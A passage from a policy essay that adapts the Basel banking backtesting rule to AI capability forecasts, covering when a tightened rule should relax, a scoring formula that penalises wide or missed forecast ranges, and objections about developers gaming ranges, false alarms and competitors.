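The Basel rule relaxes by itself as old misses drop out of the 250-day window. For AI, counting releases makes more sense than counting days, because time alone gives no evidence about the forecasts. The rule could return to normal after three results in a row fall inside the developer's forecast range.

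Three good results in a row are only weak evidence that a developer forecasts accurately. An accurate developer gets them 73 per cent of the time, but one with a 30 per cent miss rate does so 34 per cent of the time. It would take about nine in a row, or more than two years of releases, to favour accurate forecasting by ten to one. The evaluator should also judge these results against a range of the original width. Otherwise, a developer could widen its range after a miss and get the tighter rule lifted with forecasts that are almost impossible to miss.

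The Claude models show why the length of this period matters. Suppose Anthropic had published a 90 per cent range of 3 points either side of the old trend line. The matching 99 per cent range would be 4.7 points either side, and Mythos Preview would have exceeded both. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were then close to the line. A rule that relaxed after two such results would have done so just before Mythos 5, which was again well above the line. A rule that required three would still have been in force, and a rule that acted only on a second ordinary miss would have had no effect before Mythos 5. This is a single case, and a developer that raised its central forecast after Mythos Preview would have had a different record.

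The developer should be able to end the tightening early if it can explain the miss. The Basel Committee sorts explanations into errors in the bank's systems, imprecise models, bad luck or unexpected market moves, and trading after the forecast, and suggests different responses to them. In AI, if leaked test questions inflated the model's score, the developer could remove the restrictions on the model but should still repair the test. If a new training method caused the miss, the developer should not relax anything until it has successfully forecast the capabilities of a model trained with that method.

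### Objections

**Developers could make forecasts that they can never miss.** A developer might predict that its next model will score between 100 and 200. The two misses at the Canadian banks suggest that companies will do something like this when only misses have consequences.

The remedy is to make wide ranges expensive. If the error allowance must be at least half the width of the range, a developer that forecasts 20 points either side needs a buffer of 22.3 points. It would have to prepare its safeguards about 20 months ahead. That might be wasteful, but it wouldn't be unsafe. The evaluator could also publish a score for each 90 per cent range:

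score = width of the range + 20 × distance of the result outside it

Lower scores are better. If the result is 123, a range of 110 to 120 scores 10 + 20 × 3, or 70, while a range of 100 to 130 scores 30. A range of 100 to 200 scores 100, the worst of the three, because it is too wide to be informative. In the long run, a developer gets the lowest average score by stating the range it actually believes.

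Penalizing wide forecast ranges creates the opposite temptation, to report ranges that are too narrow. A developer close to a threshold, with a rival about to release a similar model, would benefit from a low forecast and a narrow range. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied appear to have understated their risk when honest reporting would have cost them most. The evaluator would therefore need to see the evidence behind a forecast and be able to reject a range much narrower than the developer's past errors justify.

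**The rule would cause too many false alarms.** Under the one-miss trigger, an accurate developer has a 57 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in eight releases. If the rule covered 20 independent tests, 88 per cent of releases would include at least one miss even with accurate ranges, and staff would soon learn to ignore the rule. It should therefore cover only a few measures, chosen in advance.

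False alarms are tolerable when they impose little burden. In this illustration, one miss leads to a one-day review, more frequent tests and earlier work on safeguards, but the developer can still release its model. The Basel Committee accepted a false-alarm rate of 10.8 per cent for a measure that ties up capital. Earlier work on safeguards could be expensive for a small developer, though, so it might reasonably set a higher trigger for that step.

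**Competitors might not follow the rule.** A developer that restricts its model when its rivals don't restrict theirs could lose customers and research time. Banks have less of this problem because the Basel standards also cover their main competitors. Even so, Manganelli lists harm to competitiveness among the drawbacks of overcautious forecasts.

Forecasting, outside scoring and a short review require few enough resources that one company could adopt them alone. The limits on research use and release are harder to justify if rivals don't adopt them too, so a developer might make them conditional on similar commitments from others. A regulator could also impose them on everyone. The EU's code of practice already includes a provision for developers to consider the accuracy of past assessments when they set safety margins. Adding a numerical scale to that provision would be a smaller step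 than creating a new system.

If one new method surprised every AI developer and a shared rule slowed them all down together, none would lose much ground to the others. This would be one advantage over the bank version, because when every bank has to raise capital at once, lending can fall and the whole economy suffers.

**A fixed rule can stay in place after the reasons for it no longer hold.** Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer after a year because it could not support the number scientifically. Any figure in this illustration, such as eight releases or 14 days, could be equally arbitrary. Developers may also change how they build models so much that the old index becomes meaningless.

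The suspension of the Basel rule in 2020 is a useful precedent. Regulators, not banks, decided on it. They first granted temporary relief, then collected evidence on what caused the misses, excluded only the misses from a three-week period and kept the rest of the rule. An AI rule could allow exceptions on similar terms. The outside evaluator would decide on each exception, which would need a written reason and an expiry date. The rule's numbers could also lapse every two years unless the developer and the evaluator renewed them.

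A developer could abuse this kind of exception, because every large surprise looks extraordinary at first. The developer should be able to propose changes to the rule at any time, but a change that weakens it should take effect only after the current tightening has ended. Otherwise the developer could weaken the rule as soon as it became inconvenient.
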